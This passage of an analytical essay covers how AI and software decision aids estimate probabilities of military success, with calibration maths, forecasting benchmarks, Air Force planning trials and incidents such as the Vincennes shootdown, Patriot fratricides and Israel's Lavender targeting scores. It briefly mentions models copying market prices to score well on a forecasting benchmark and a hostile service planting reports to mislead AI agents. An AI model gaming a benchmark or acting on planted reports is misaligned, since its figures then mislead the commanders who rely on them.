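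The volunteers had not learned which cells were hard to judge. Accuracy rose by about three or four percentage points in every group, with no clear difference between groups. The first group had become less sure of all their answers. Lower confidence suited them because they were right about 70 percent of the time but often answered as if they were nearly certain. The recalibrated AI's accuracy justified its higher confidence, but that confidence was a poor guide for people who were much less accurate.

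The paper connects this with a 2025 study by Li and colleagues, in which people's self-confidence moved towards the average confidence of the AI they worked with. The shift lasted and worsened calibration for the majority, who were already overconfident. The blood-cell volunteers who saw the confident display did not get measurably worse, perhaps because nearly half of their first answers were already at the extremes.

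A cautious display could harm people who are underconfident, such as the Canadian analysts whose forecasts Mandel and Barnes audited. They would presumably need a bolder example. The experiment also used one task in one sitting, so it cannot show whether the improvement lasts or carries over to judging a plan of attack.

### Truth, today's decision and teaching

The display that teaches people best may not lead to the best immediate decisions. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* cites a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people made more accurate decisions when the AI's stated confidence was made more extreme, apparently because they trusted it more.

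Suppose an attack's true chance of success is 80 percent, and two commanders will each attack only if they believe the chance is at least two thirds. The first starts with an estimate of 50 percent and moves halfway towards any figure the adviser shows. The second adopts the adviser's figure.

| Purpose of the display | Figure shown | Commander who moves halfway | Commander who adopts the figure |
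|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the estimate truthfully | 80 percent | 65 percent, holds back | 80 percent, attacks |
| Push today's decision | 95 percent | 72.5 percent, attacks | 95 percent, attacks |
| Teach caution | 65 percent | 57.5 percent, holds back | 65 percent, holds back |

If success is worth 100 and failure −200, the attack is worth 40 on average, so the exaggerated figure helps the first commander. But if the adviser also shows 75 percent for an attack with a true chance of 60 percent, the second commander will launch it and lose 20 on average. The designer would have to know how much each commander discounts the advice, and a commander who discovered the exaggeration would discount the advice further. The cautious figure makes both commanders miss a good attack.

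An adviser used in real operations should therefore show its calibrated estimate. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* similarly argues that the calibrated probability should stay available and that any adjustment made for teaching should be disclosed. Such adjustments are better suited to training exercises, where a missed attack harms no one.

### Whether odds discourage boldness

Antonio Salinas, a US Army officer, and David Gioe, a scholar of intelligence, fear that even accurate odds could make commanders timid. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, they describe three gambles they think software would have rejected. About 10,000 Athenians and allies charged more than 20,000 Persians at Marathon. At Gettysburg in 1863, Colonel Joshua Chamberlain's regiment, nearly out of ammunition, charged downhill with bayonets. Eisenhower launched the Normandy landings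 during a short break in a storm.

Low odds alone are no reason to reject a plan. If *S* is the value of success, *F* the value of failure and *N* the value of not attacking, the decision threshold is

$$p^* = \frac{N - F}{S - F}$$

The examples so far have set *N* at 0, but Chamberlain could not count on being safe if he stayed put. Suppose *S* is 100, *F* is −200, and his regiment had a 10 percent chance of holding the hill without a charge. If losing the hill was equally bad either way, *N* is 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 200 = −170, and the threshold for charging falls to 10 percent. A charge with a 30 percent chance of success was then the better choice. An adviser that reported 30 percent for charging and 10 percent for waiting would have supported the charge, while a fixed rule against plans below 70 percent would have ruled out both options.

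Normandy is a weak example for a different reason. Salinas and Gioe themselves write that the Allies had Atlantic weather data that the Germans lacked and used them to find the break in the storm, so Eisenhower acted on a better forecast. They also acknowledge that Gallipoli, Market Garden and Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union were bold too, and that people remember the gambles that worked.

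The 2017 experiments give the objection limited support. Numerical probabilities reduced support for the hostage rescue among the Air University students, but their average of 4.52 was above the middle of the scale. Numbers did not significantly reduce support among the War College officials when the odds were favourable. The experiments gave no values for success and failure, so nobody can say whether the cautious participants were too timid or the others too bold. In *War and Chance*, Friedman argues that assessing probabilities is sometimes logically necessary for a sound choice. In decisions like these, a commander needs at least a rough idea of the odds to tell a justified gamble from a reckless one.

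Salinas and Gioe are more persuasive about what happens after a failure. Suppose an attack has a 40 percent chance of success, and the army values success at 100 and failure at −50. The attack is worth 10 on average. But if an inquiry will quote the machine's 40 percent against the commander, failure may feel like −150 to the commander, who would then attack only if the chance of success were above 60 percent and would reject an attack the army should want. Recording the stakes beside the probability would help, because an inquiry could then see why 40 percent was good enough.

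They also warn that forces which follow such advice may become predictable. An enemy who knows that a commander never attacks when the estimated chance of success is below 70 percent can leave the difficult sectors thinly defended. The chance of success there then rises, and an adviser that relies on old patterns of defence will underestimate it. The adviser could also underestimate the chance of success when it depends on morale or shock, which Salinas and Gioe expect software to undervalue. A commander who sees such an error has good reason to depart from the adviser's figure, and should record the reason and a revised estimate before the attack. The staff can then check later whether the commander's revised estimates are more accurate than the adviser's.

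## Tests of AI models' probabilities and plans

Two AI advisers can show "80 percent" for the same attack even if one simulated the battle and the other only generated a number that fits the sentence. A staff needs to know how the software produced the figure before interpreting it.

### Where the number comes from

Many military AI systems are classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories such as "tank" and "truck". A classifier computes a raw score for each category and converts the scores into figures that add up to 100 percent. With two categories, the usual formula is

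$$p_1 = \frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2}}$$

where *z* is a raw score. Scores of 2.2 and 0 give 90 percent. If the category is "tank", this is at best the chance that the object is a tank. To get a chance of success, developers would have to train a classifier on past operations labelled as successes or failures, then check its figures on operations it had not seen.

A language model produces text one word or word fragment at a time and gives every possible next one a probability. When a user asks whether an attack will succeed, the model might give 48 percent to "yes", 12 percent to "no" and the rest to openings such as "probably". If only "yes" and "no" are counted, "yes" gets 80 percent. That figure describes how the text is likely to continue, and rewording the question can change it. It would be a probability of success only if about 80 percent of the attacks given that figure succeeded.

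The model can also write "80 percent" in its answer. It generates this number like any other text, so the number may not match the model's next-word probabilities or any calculation, though it can still be well calibrated. Most tests of AI forecasting use written percentages, and only comparing them with a record of outcomes can show whether they are accurate.

An adviser linked to a combat simulation can report the share of simulated battles that a plan wins. The staff has to recalibrate that share against results in the field. It should also check that the adviser ran the simulation, because language models can be poor at guessing what a simulation would show. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) gave 24 models written reports on simulated worlds, asked what would happen next, and replayed each world about 1,000 times to find the true odds. In FreeCiv, a strategy game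 in which five computer-run civilisations compete, no model forecast as accurately as the base rate from other games when the true odds were between 5 and 95 percent, though nine models beat it on rarer events. In a simulated epidemic, only seven of the 24 beat a forecast from standard epidemic equations. The researchers mostly used the lowest reasoning settings, so the models might have done better with more reasoning.

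### A hundred answers from one model

Software can also put the same question to a model 100 times and report how often it gives each answer. If 80 of the answers are "the attack succeeds", the 80 percent measures how consistent the model's answers are. A model that makes the same mistake every time would score 100 percent. As with next-word probabilities, developers would have to show that attacks with 80 percent agreement succeed about 80 percent of the time before commanders could treat the figure as the chance of success.

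The 100 answers all come from the same training and briefing, so they are not independent. If the briefing wrongly lists a bridge as intact, every answer may rely on crossing it. By the formula for the effective number of wargames, 100 answers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 carry about as much information as two independent answers, and 1,000 would carry hardly any more.

Using several different models helps less than one might expect from their number. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) reports that four leading models made similar predictions and could not beat the betting market, though their calibration differed sharply. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, found in its spring 2026 tournament that a team of the two best AI forecasters ("bots") did better than the best bot alone. Teams of up to ten did about as well as the pair,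 and larger teams did worse, apparently because they included weaker bots.

Repeating a question still helps average out random variation, and Metaculus has its own bots forecast each question five times. Wide disagreement between the answers is also a sign that a staff shouldn't rely on any one of them.

### Forecasts of real events

Most evidence on AI forecasting comes from questions about politics, economics, science and sport. Researchers often compare AI systems with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments.

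AI models have quickly closed the gap with superforecasters on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a Brier score of 0.117, and Grok 4.20, which the testers ran in October 2025, scored 0.102. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that superforecasters were then 0.017 ahead of the leading models. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 the best systems, from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

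In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to the comparison on the grounds that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, mostly working alone, while the AI systems keep improving. The two groups also answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty, and it acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

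Another objection, more important for military use, is that models can copy market prices on some ForecastBench questions. These questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* cites the institute's finding that GPT-4.5, when shown the market prices, submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Copying is a sensible way to get a good score, but a model advising a brigade commander on an attack on a town would have no market price to copy.

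Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having people and bots answer the same new questions, and it hides the people's forecasts from the bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities for the actual outcome. A gap of 0.26 is equivalent to the professionals giving that outcome 60 percent and the bots about 59.8. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points, equivalent to 60 percent against 49. The best AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as very good human forecasters.

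*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested several recent models on 287 questions posed as of 1 July 2026, with searches limited to material published before that date. Without searching, Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate, with a Brier score of about 0.20. With searching, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and two open-weight models all scored about 0.18. Always answering 50 percent would score 0.25. On the 54 questions that had a market price, the best three models scored slightly better than the market.

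Wang and colleagues also found that on about a quarter of the questions the models did worse on average than a 50 percent forecast. This does not by itself show that the models forecast badly, because a calibrated forecaster who says 75 percent every time will also do worse than a 50 percent forecast on the quarter of questions where the event does not happen.

An AI forecast can also be useful when it is less accurate than another source. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), the best language model had a Brier score of 0.095 on 4,974 questions, and a recalibrated outside forecast scored a better 0.076. Combining language models with the outside forecast lowered the score to about 0.073. The gain was small, but it suggests that a staff could learn from an adviser less accurate than its own planners if the two make different mistakes.

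### Forecasts that depend on a plan

A win probability is a conditional forecast, a type that Mandel and Barnes left out of their Canadian audit. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

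In the real world, researchers can observe only the outcome of the plan that was chosen, but in a simulation they can return to a saved moment, change one thing and run events forward again. Lee and colleagues did this with a vaccination campaign in their simulated epidemic. All 23 models in the comparison beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine, so they could take some account of an intervention.

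The strategy game was harder for the models. The researchers told them one fact about the period after the saved moment and asked them to revise their forecasts. When the fact should have moved an estimate by more than five percentage points, the models moved it in the right direction 86 to 94 percent of the time. But they often moved it by the wrong amount, and on average the revised forecasts were no more accurate than the originals. An adviser with this weakness might lower its estimate from 70 to 65 percent after learning that a bridge is down, when the true chance has fallen to 30 percent.

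Models also differ in how well they use news as it arrives. *FutureSim* (2026) gives AI agents new information each day and lets them revise their forecasts. GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved by similar amounts, while Qwen3.6 Plus barely improved.

Lee and colleagues found a different error with rare events in a city-building game. Every model overestimated the probability of events whose true probability averaged 1.5 percent, with average forecasts from 5 to 30 percent. Such errors can compound in a military plan. If a plan can fail in 20 unrelated ways, each with a 1.5 percent chance, it has a 74 percent chance of avoiding them all. An adviser that puts each at 5 percent would calculate a 36 percent chance.

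### Guessing and calibration

If a model invents a fact, such as the weight a bridge can bear, its estimate of the chance of winning can be unreliable even if its forecasting is otherwise sound. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer, as a share of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

The firm calls this figure the hallucination rate. It does not measure calibration, because it leaves out correct answers and the model's confidence. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, guesses wrongly on six and declines four has a hallucination rate of 60 percent, although 94 percent of the answers it gives are right. A model that answers 40 correctly, guesses wrongly on six and declines 54 has a rate of only 10 percent, but 87 percent of its answers are right. Both models are perfectly calibrated if the first attaches 94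 percent confidence to its answers and the second 87 percent.

An adviser with little information should give a probability close to the base rate and state how little information it has. Declining to answer is often the best response to a question of fact, but it is less useful for a forecast, since nobody knows whether an attack will succeed.

### Calibration curves and recalibration

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports a test in which a leading language model estimated its chance of solving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. Its estimates averaged 62 percent, which implied about 54 solutions, but it solved nine. The estimates' Brier score, which measures forecast error, was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50 percent.

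The estimates were still somewhat useful for ranking problems. When one solved and one unsolved problem were picked at random, the model had given the solved one a higher chance about 71 percent of the time. Recalibration is meant to correct the numbers while keeping such a ranking.

One method adjusts a forecast by halving the logarithm of its odds, which is the same as taking the square root of the odds. A 90 percent forecast has odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 75 percent. Mandel and Barnes used the same formula for Canadian analysts, but with a power of 2.2 instead of one half. Taking the square root pulls every forecast towards 50 percent, which suits a forecaster whose high estimates are too high and whose low estimates are too low.

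The mathematical estimates have a different fault. Nearly all of them are far too high, so they need to be shifted downwards. Dividing all the odds by 16 lowers the expected number of solutions to about nine, while halving the log-odds leaves it at 49.

| Average stated chance | Problems | Solved | After halving the log-odds | After dividing the odds by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5 percent | 42 | 2 | 51 percent | 6 percent |
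| 62.1 percent | 19 | 1 | 56 percent | 9 percent |
| 72.4 percent | 17 | 3 | 62 percent | 14 percent |
| 82.5 percent | 8 | 3 | 68 percent | 23 percent |
| 90 percent | 1 | 0 | 75 percent | 36 percent |

A common formula combines the two corrections:

$$\ln\frac{t}{1-t} = a\,\ln\frac{f}{1-f} + b$$

Here *f* is the stated probability and *t* is the corrected one. *a* spreads the forecasts out or pulls them in, and *b* moves them all up or down. Dividing the odds by 16 means setting *a* to 1 and *b* to about −2.8. The 16 comes from the same nine successes that it corrects, so the correction would need testing on new problems.

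*When Do Language Models Add Value?* uses isotonic recalibration, which makes fewer assumptions about the shape of the error. This method replaces stated probabilities with observed frequencies, but merges neighbouring groups wherever the higher-rated group had a lower success rate. In the table, the single problem rated at 90 percent went unsolved, so the method merges it with the eight rated at about 82.5 percent. Three of those nine problems were solved, so all nine get a recalibrated probability of 33 percent. With so few cases, one more success would change that figure a lot.

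Forecasting tournaments suggest that such corrections are worthwhile. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winning bot makers average several forecasts, recalibrate the result and set limits on how close it can come to 0 or 100 percent.

### How training changes calibration

Developers can also try to improve calibration while training a model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains the use of proper scoring rules, which give a forecaster the best expected score for stating its true estimate. The Brier score is one. If an event has probability *q* and the model states *p*, the expected penalty is

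$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The model can change only the term (*p* − *q*)², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Training that rewards only correct yes-or-no answers does not reward making *p* equal *q*. If an event has a 60 percent chance, answering "yes" earns the same average reward whether the model reports 60 or 99 percent confidence.

*Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes a small open model trained on about 2,100 forecasting questions. The average gap between its stated probabilities and the observed frequencies fell from 18.5 to 12.8 percentage points. Calibration also improved in versions of the experiment without web searches. But a gap of nearly 13 points is still large for a commander, since events given a 75 percent chance could happen only 62 percent of the time, which is below a two-thirds threshold.

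Other training can make forecasts worse. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 model, each before and after additional training to follow instructions. The models forecast simulated epidemics that grew quickly until a public-health measure reversed them. Both the larger size and the additional training made the forecasts worse, and the two effects reinforced each other. Neither harmed the forecasts to a comparable degree when growth continued steadily.

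### New enemies and deception

Merrill and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. They tested about 30 models on figures from periods of rapid growth in COVID-19 cases, American house prices and consumer prices during hyperinflation. More capable models detected the growth better and projected it further, so they made larger errors when it stopped. An AI adviser could make the same mistake about an army that advances further each day until its fuel runs out.

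The models often mentioned that the trend might break. When forecasting Brazilian prices for the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that hyperinflation "could also stabilize" through currency reform. Its forecasts still followed the trend, and its central forecasts were about seven million times too high.

Yes-or-no questions can hide this problem. A forecast that prices will rise above a set level gets the same Brier score whether the model's central estimate is slightly too high or far too high. When Merrill and colleagues turned the same forecasts into yes-or-no predictions, the more capable models looked better. A staff that tests an adviser only on whether attacks succeed may miss very large errors in the adviser's forecasts of losses or ammunition use.

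Merrill and colleagues also found that more capable models did worse on long-range forecasts in FreeCiv, but Lee and colleagues later found that more capable models did better over every period. In the later test, the models' typical error was to expect too little growth. At 150 turns ahead, about 56 percent of outcomes exceeded the level that the models had given a 25 percent chance of being exceeded. Lowering every forecast to correct for collapses would have made these errors worse.

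Recalibration has this problem in general because it assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, give the example of models that predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains until the COVID-19 pandemic changed people's habits in 2020. They add that, apart from those based on physics, few models of tactics or operations have ever been adequately validated.

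Some changes are easy to correct for if the staff knows about them. Suppose half the attacks in exercises succeed, and the staff has learned to correct the adviser's 90 percent ratings to 75. Against a stronger enemy, only one attack in five succeeds, but the adviser is still as good at telling promising attacks from poor ones. The overall odds of success have fallen from even to 1 to 4, so the staff should divide the adviser's corrected odds by four. Odds of 3 to 1 become 3 to 4, or 43 percent. The staff can't make this correction at the start of a war, because nobody knows the new success rate yet.

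Deception is harder to correct for because it changes what the adviser's evidence means. Suppose the adviser rates an attack at 90 percent when its sensors see few defenders, and 75 percent of such attacks succeeded in exercises. A new enemy hides reserves in 40 percent of the sectors that look weak, and attacks there succeed only 10 percent of the time. The success rate for attacks with the corrected 75 percent rating is now

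$$0.6 \times 75 + 0.4 \times 10 = 49 \text{ percent}$$

If the enemy hides reserves in 80 percent of those sectors, the rate falls to 23 percent. The sectors that look weakest may then be worse places to attack than those the adviser rates at 50 percent. Halving the log-odds or dividing the odds cannot fix this, because both leave the ratings in the same order. The adviser needs different evidence, such as a patrol's report on whether the sector is empty.

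An enemy can also aim its deception at the adviser's known weaknesses. Wang and colleagues found that AI agents sometimes trusted unofficial reports over newer official statements or followed a public consensus that proved wrong. A hostile intelligence service could exploit these habits by planting unofficial reports and repeating them in many places.

### The Air Force trials

In its second DASH experiment, in 2025, the US Air Force compared software with human planners at choosing weapons and aircraft to strike a set of targets. The humans produced three plans in about 16 minutes, and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Some of the software's plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude said the errors were subtle, such as not accounting for which sensor suits the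 weather. The developers had only two weeks to build their tools.

The U.S. Air Force described the software as being as accurate as the human planners. Both accounts can be true, since people also produce unworkable plans. The larger difference was in how many plans someone would have to check. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems, or roughly 300 per problem. The Air Force mentions one case in which 70 percent of the recommendations were valid and a single change to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90 percent. At 70 percent, 90 plans in a set of 300 would be invalid.

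Ranking so many plans by win probability also tends to put an overestimate at the top. Suppose 300 plans each have a true 50 percent chance of success, and the adviser's estimates are right on average but typically miss by ten points in either direction. The highest estimate will be close to 80 percent. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. A staff that reads only the top recommendation should therefore recalibrate using the plans that the adviser ranks first, rather than all the plans it generates.

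The third trial's viability rates compare the best of several AI tools (97 percent) with typical human performance (48 percent). Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately put the people under stress and gave them unfamiliar problems. One participant had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of briefing documents, but the people forgot or misremembered some of what they had read.

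A real war would also bring stress and unfamiliar problems, so the machine's advantage may matter in practice. But Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in producing a plan that a force can carry out. Henley reports that the simulation could not fully include weather, so staff added effects such as airfield closures by hand. This limited how well the trial could test whether the software had overcome the earlier errors about weather.

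The 97 percent also reveals almost nothing about the chance of winning. If an unviable plan cannot succeed, then

$$P(\text{win}) = P(\text{viable}) \times P(\text{win} \mid \text{viable})$$

The trial measured only the first factor. If 30 percent of the machine's viable plans won and 70 percent of the human planners' viable plans did, the overall chance of winning would be 29 percent for the machine and 34 percent for the humans, despite the humans' much lower viability rate. People can also discard unviable plans before carrying them out, which would raise their chance further. To find the second factor, the Air Force would have to play the plans out against an opponent who fights back and count how many win.

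## Decision aids in combat from Aegis to Maven

The Air Force tested its planning software in simulated battles. Inquiries and press investigations describe what happened when crews and commanders used decision aids in combat. These aids tracked or identified targets, and the public accounts do not show that any of them estimated whether an operation would succeed. But each gave someone information to act on, often within minutes.

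### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airfield that served both airliners and fighters. Seven minutes later the ship shot the plane down, killing about 290 people. The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that combines radar tracking, displays and missile control. Aegis recorded its data on tape, so investigators could compare what the consoles showed with what the crew reported.

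The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) establishes that Aegis correctly tracked the aircraft climbing steadily along a civilian air route, but the crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them. An operator had briefly picked up a military identification code, possibly from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and announced an F-14. Shortly before the ship fired, a petty officer reported several times that the aircraft was losing height, though his own console would have shown it climbing. The air-defence officer advising Captain Rogers passed this on without checking his own console. The large screens Rogers watched could not show altitude.

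The official record does not support the claim by Kahn and colleagues that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected its output. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. It supplied position, speed and height, and people had to work out the identity. The crew labeled the aircraft an F-14 in the system. According to General George Crist, the regional commander, this gave the label the standing of an authoritative identification.

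Medical experts who advised the investigators suggested that the petty officer expected an attack and, under stress, misperceived data that did not fit. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* instead attributes the error to a change in track numbers. The computer had given the airliner a new number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy jet. When Rogers asked about the old number, the crew correctly told him that the aircraft was descending, but that aircraft was the jet. If this explanation is right, the way Aegis assigned numbers contributed to the disaster, and training the crew to read altitudes more carefully would not have fixed the problem.

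Several people helped set the threshold for firing. The task force directed ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Rogers proposed firing at 20 nautical miles, and the task force commander agreed, provided that Rogers warned the aircraft first. Rogers held back at 20 miles because the ship had detected no electronic signals to confirm the threat. He fired when the aircraft was about ten miles away, near the closest range at which he thought he could still defend the ship.

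Crist thought the false report of a dive might have been pivotal, while Crowe doubted that it was decisive. The answer depends on how likely an attack had to be before Rogers would fire. Suppose he started with even odds that the aircraft was attacking, and that 80 percent of attackers but only 20 percent of airliners would be descending at that point. The false report would raise his estimate to 80 percent, while a correct report of a climb would lower it to 20 percent. The false report was therefore decisive if he needed more than a 50 percent chance of an attack, but if he would fire at anything above 10 percent, he would have fired either way. Crowe seems to have had a low threshold in mind, since he wrote that Rogers could suspect the aircraft "until proved otherwise".

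The captain of a nearby ship, USS Sides, saw the aircraft climbing and judged it to be an airliner. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he assumed the Vincennes had a better picture from its Aegis radar, so he did not pass on his assessment. Kahn and colleagues cite the disaster as a case of algorithm aversion, but it also involved an officer trusting a machine over his own correct judgment.

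### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

The US Patriot air-defence missile system classified objects by their flight paths and other features, and showed crews a symbol for each. On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The US crew believed the incorrect classification and fired, killing both airmen.

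The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) traces the error to several earlier decisions and faults. The software's criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault the airmen did not know about. The battery lacked one set of identification codes, and its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

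The software therefore largely set the threshold for firing. Its designers had chosen broad criteria, which determined how readily Patriot would classify an aircraft as a missile. The rules of engagement then allowed the crew to fire in self-defence based on that classification.

Patriot also misclassified an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and a crew shot it down, killing the pilot. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US batteries. Nine successfully engaged enemy missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18 percent. Operational tests had already shown that the software could misclassify aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this. An Army board of inquiry thought the system "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, since they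 did what the Army had taught them.

Patriot crews had learned to react quickly and trust the software, which makes sense when many missiles arrive at once. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and only nine ballistic missile engagements in 30 days. If Patriot had misclassified one flight in 4,500 as a missile, it would have produced about nine false alarms. A missile symbol would then have had about an even chance of marking a real missile. An aid that searches sonar images for mines has the same problem where mines are rare.

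The board recommended giving operators more control. This would help most if they had other evidence to check the classification against. The officer on the Vincennes had that evidence on his console, while the Patriot crew could reach headquarters only through another battery's radio relay. The Patriot crew might have spared the Tornado if they had been more sceptical of their system's classification, whereas the Vincennes crew needed to pay more attention to their system's data.

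### Lavender's suspicion scores

Much less is publicly known about Lavender, a more recent Israeli system. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes it as software that gives residents of Gaza a numerical score for their suspected likelihood of belonging to an armed group. Israeli officers reportedly set the score above which the military could mark someone as a target. A Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald says the score is a percentage. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing address or phone number could raise it.

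Human Rights Watch thinks Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses positive-unlabelled learning. Developers give the software examples of people the military already suspects, along with data on a much larger population whose status is unknown. The software then looks for people in the larger group who resemble the examples. A score produced this way may not equal the probability that someone is a militant. In the simplest case, where the known militants are a random sample of all militants,

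$$P(\text{already labelled} \mid \text{data}) = c \times P(\text{militant} \mid \text{data})$$

Here *c* is the share of all militants whom the military has labelled. If it has labelled one in four, someone who is certainly a militant would score only 25 percent until the developers corrected for *c*. They would have to estimate *c* to do so. The labelled militants are also unlikely to be a random sample, because some militants are easier to detect than others.

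According to Ynetnews, the intelligence unit checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions and concluded that it was 90 percent accurate. The military then approved Lavender for extensive use. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) excerpts an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham in which a source described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. Officers reportedly knew that about 10 percent of the identifications were errors.

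The Post's sources gave a wider range of review times, from three minutes to five hours for targets recommended by Lavender and Gospel, a system that helps find buildings and other military targets. They said the military had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. In some cases soldiers attacked without any confirmation. The accounts may describe different units or weeks of the war.

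Israel's military, the IDF, rejects much of this. In a reply to the Guardian, it called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the military may attack, and said analysts must verify each target independently. It also denied using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist, which is hard to reconcile with a 2023 presentation, cited by Human Rights Watch, in which an Israeli intelligence officer described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". The IDF could require independent checks and soldiers could still have skipped them, as reported. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the systems.

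Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. They argue that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders accepted. They cite the Post, which reported longer reviews and so partly supports them. But the Post also reported attacks without confirmation, and it did not say what score commanders required. The researchers' explanation is plausible, since someone has to choose the cut-off, but it does not rule out careless checking.

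### The threshold as a command decision

A commander who lowers the required score gets more targets and more mistakes. The invented figures below show how an overall accuracy rate can hide this. Each step down in the required score adds 5,000 people to the target list.

| Lowest score accepted | People marked | Wrongly marked | Accuracy of the whole list | Accuracy among the last 5,000 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
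| 90 | 5,000 | 100 | 98 percent | 98 percent |
| 80 | 10,000 | 400 | 96 percent | 94 percent |
| 70 | 15,000 | 1,500 | 90 percent | 78 percent |
| 60 | 20,000 | 4,000 | 80 percent | 50 percent |

Lowering the cut-off from 80 to 70 adds 5,000 people to the list, of whom 3,900 are militants and 1,100, more than one in five, are not. An officer could still truthfully report 90 percent accuracy for the whole list. Whether to accept that exchange is a judgment about lives, law and military need that the software cannot make.

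Choosing a cut-off, like choosing any decision threshold, implies a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake is. If the score is a calibrated probability and only the two possible mistakes matter, a cut-off of 90 percent implies that striking a civilian is nine times as bad as sparing a militant, while a cut-off of 70 percent implies that it is only about 2.3 times as bad. An officer who lowers the setting from 90 to 70 has changed that judgment, perhaps without ever discussing it. This comparison leaves out bystanders and legal limits. Human Rights Watch notes that the laws of war presume that a person is a civilian.

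The cut-off matters more when the checks that follow are weaker. If analysts investigate every person thoroughly, it mainly determines whom they investigate, but if they only confirm that the person is male, it largely determines whom the military attacks. Ynetnews quotes an intelligence officer who described constant pressure to produce more targets. Such pressure can lead a force to lower the cut-off and shorten the checks at the same time. Reviewing 100 targets a day would take analysts a total of five hours at three minutes per target, or 500 hours at five hours per target.

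The Post reports that intelligence summaries did not show senior leaders whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human analysts. A person who scored just above the cut-off could therefore look the same to those leaders as one identified by several independent sources.

Accuracy measured in a sample may also not last. Israel ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza in October 2023. If changing addresses or phones still raised a person's score, displaced civilians could have looked more suspicious.

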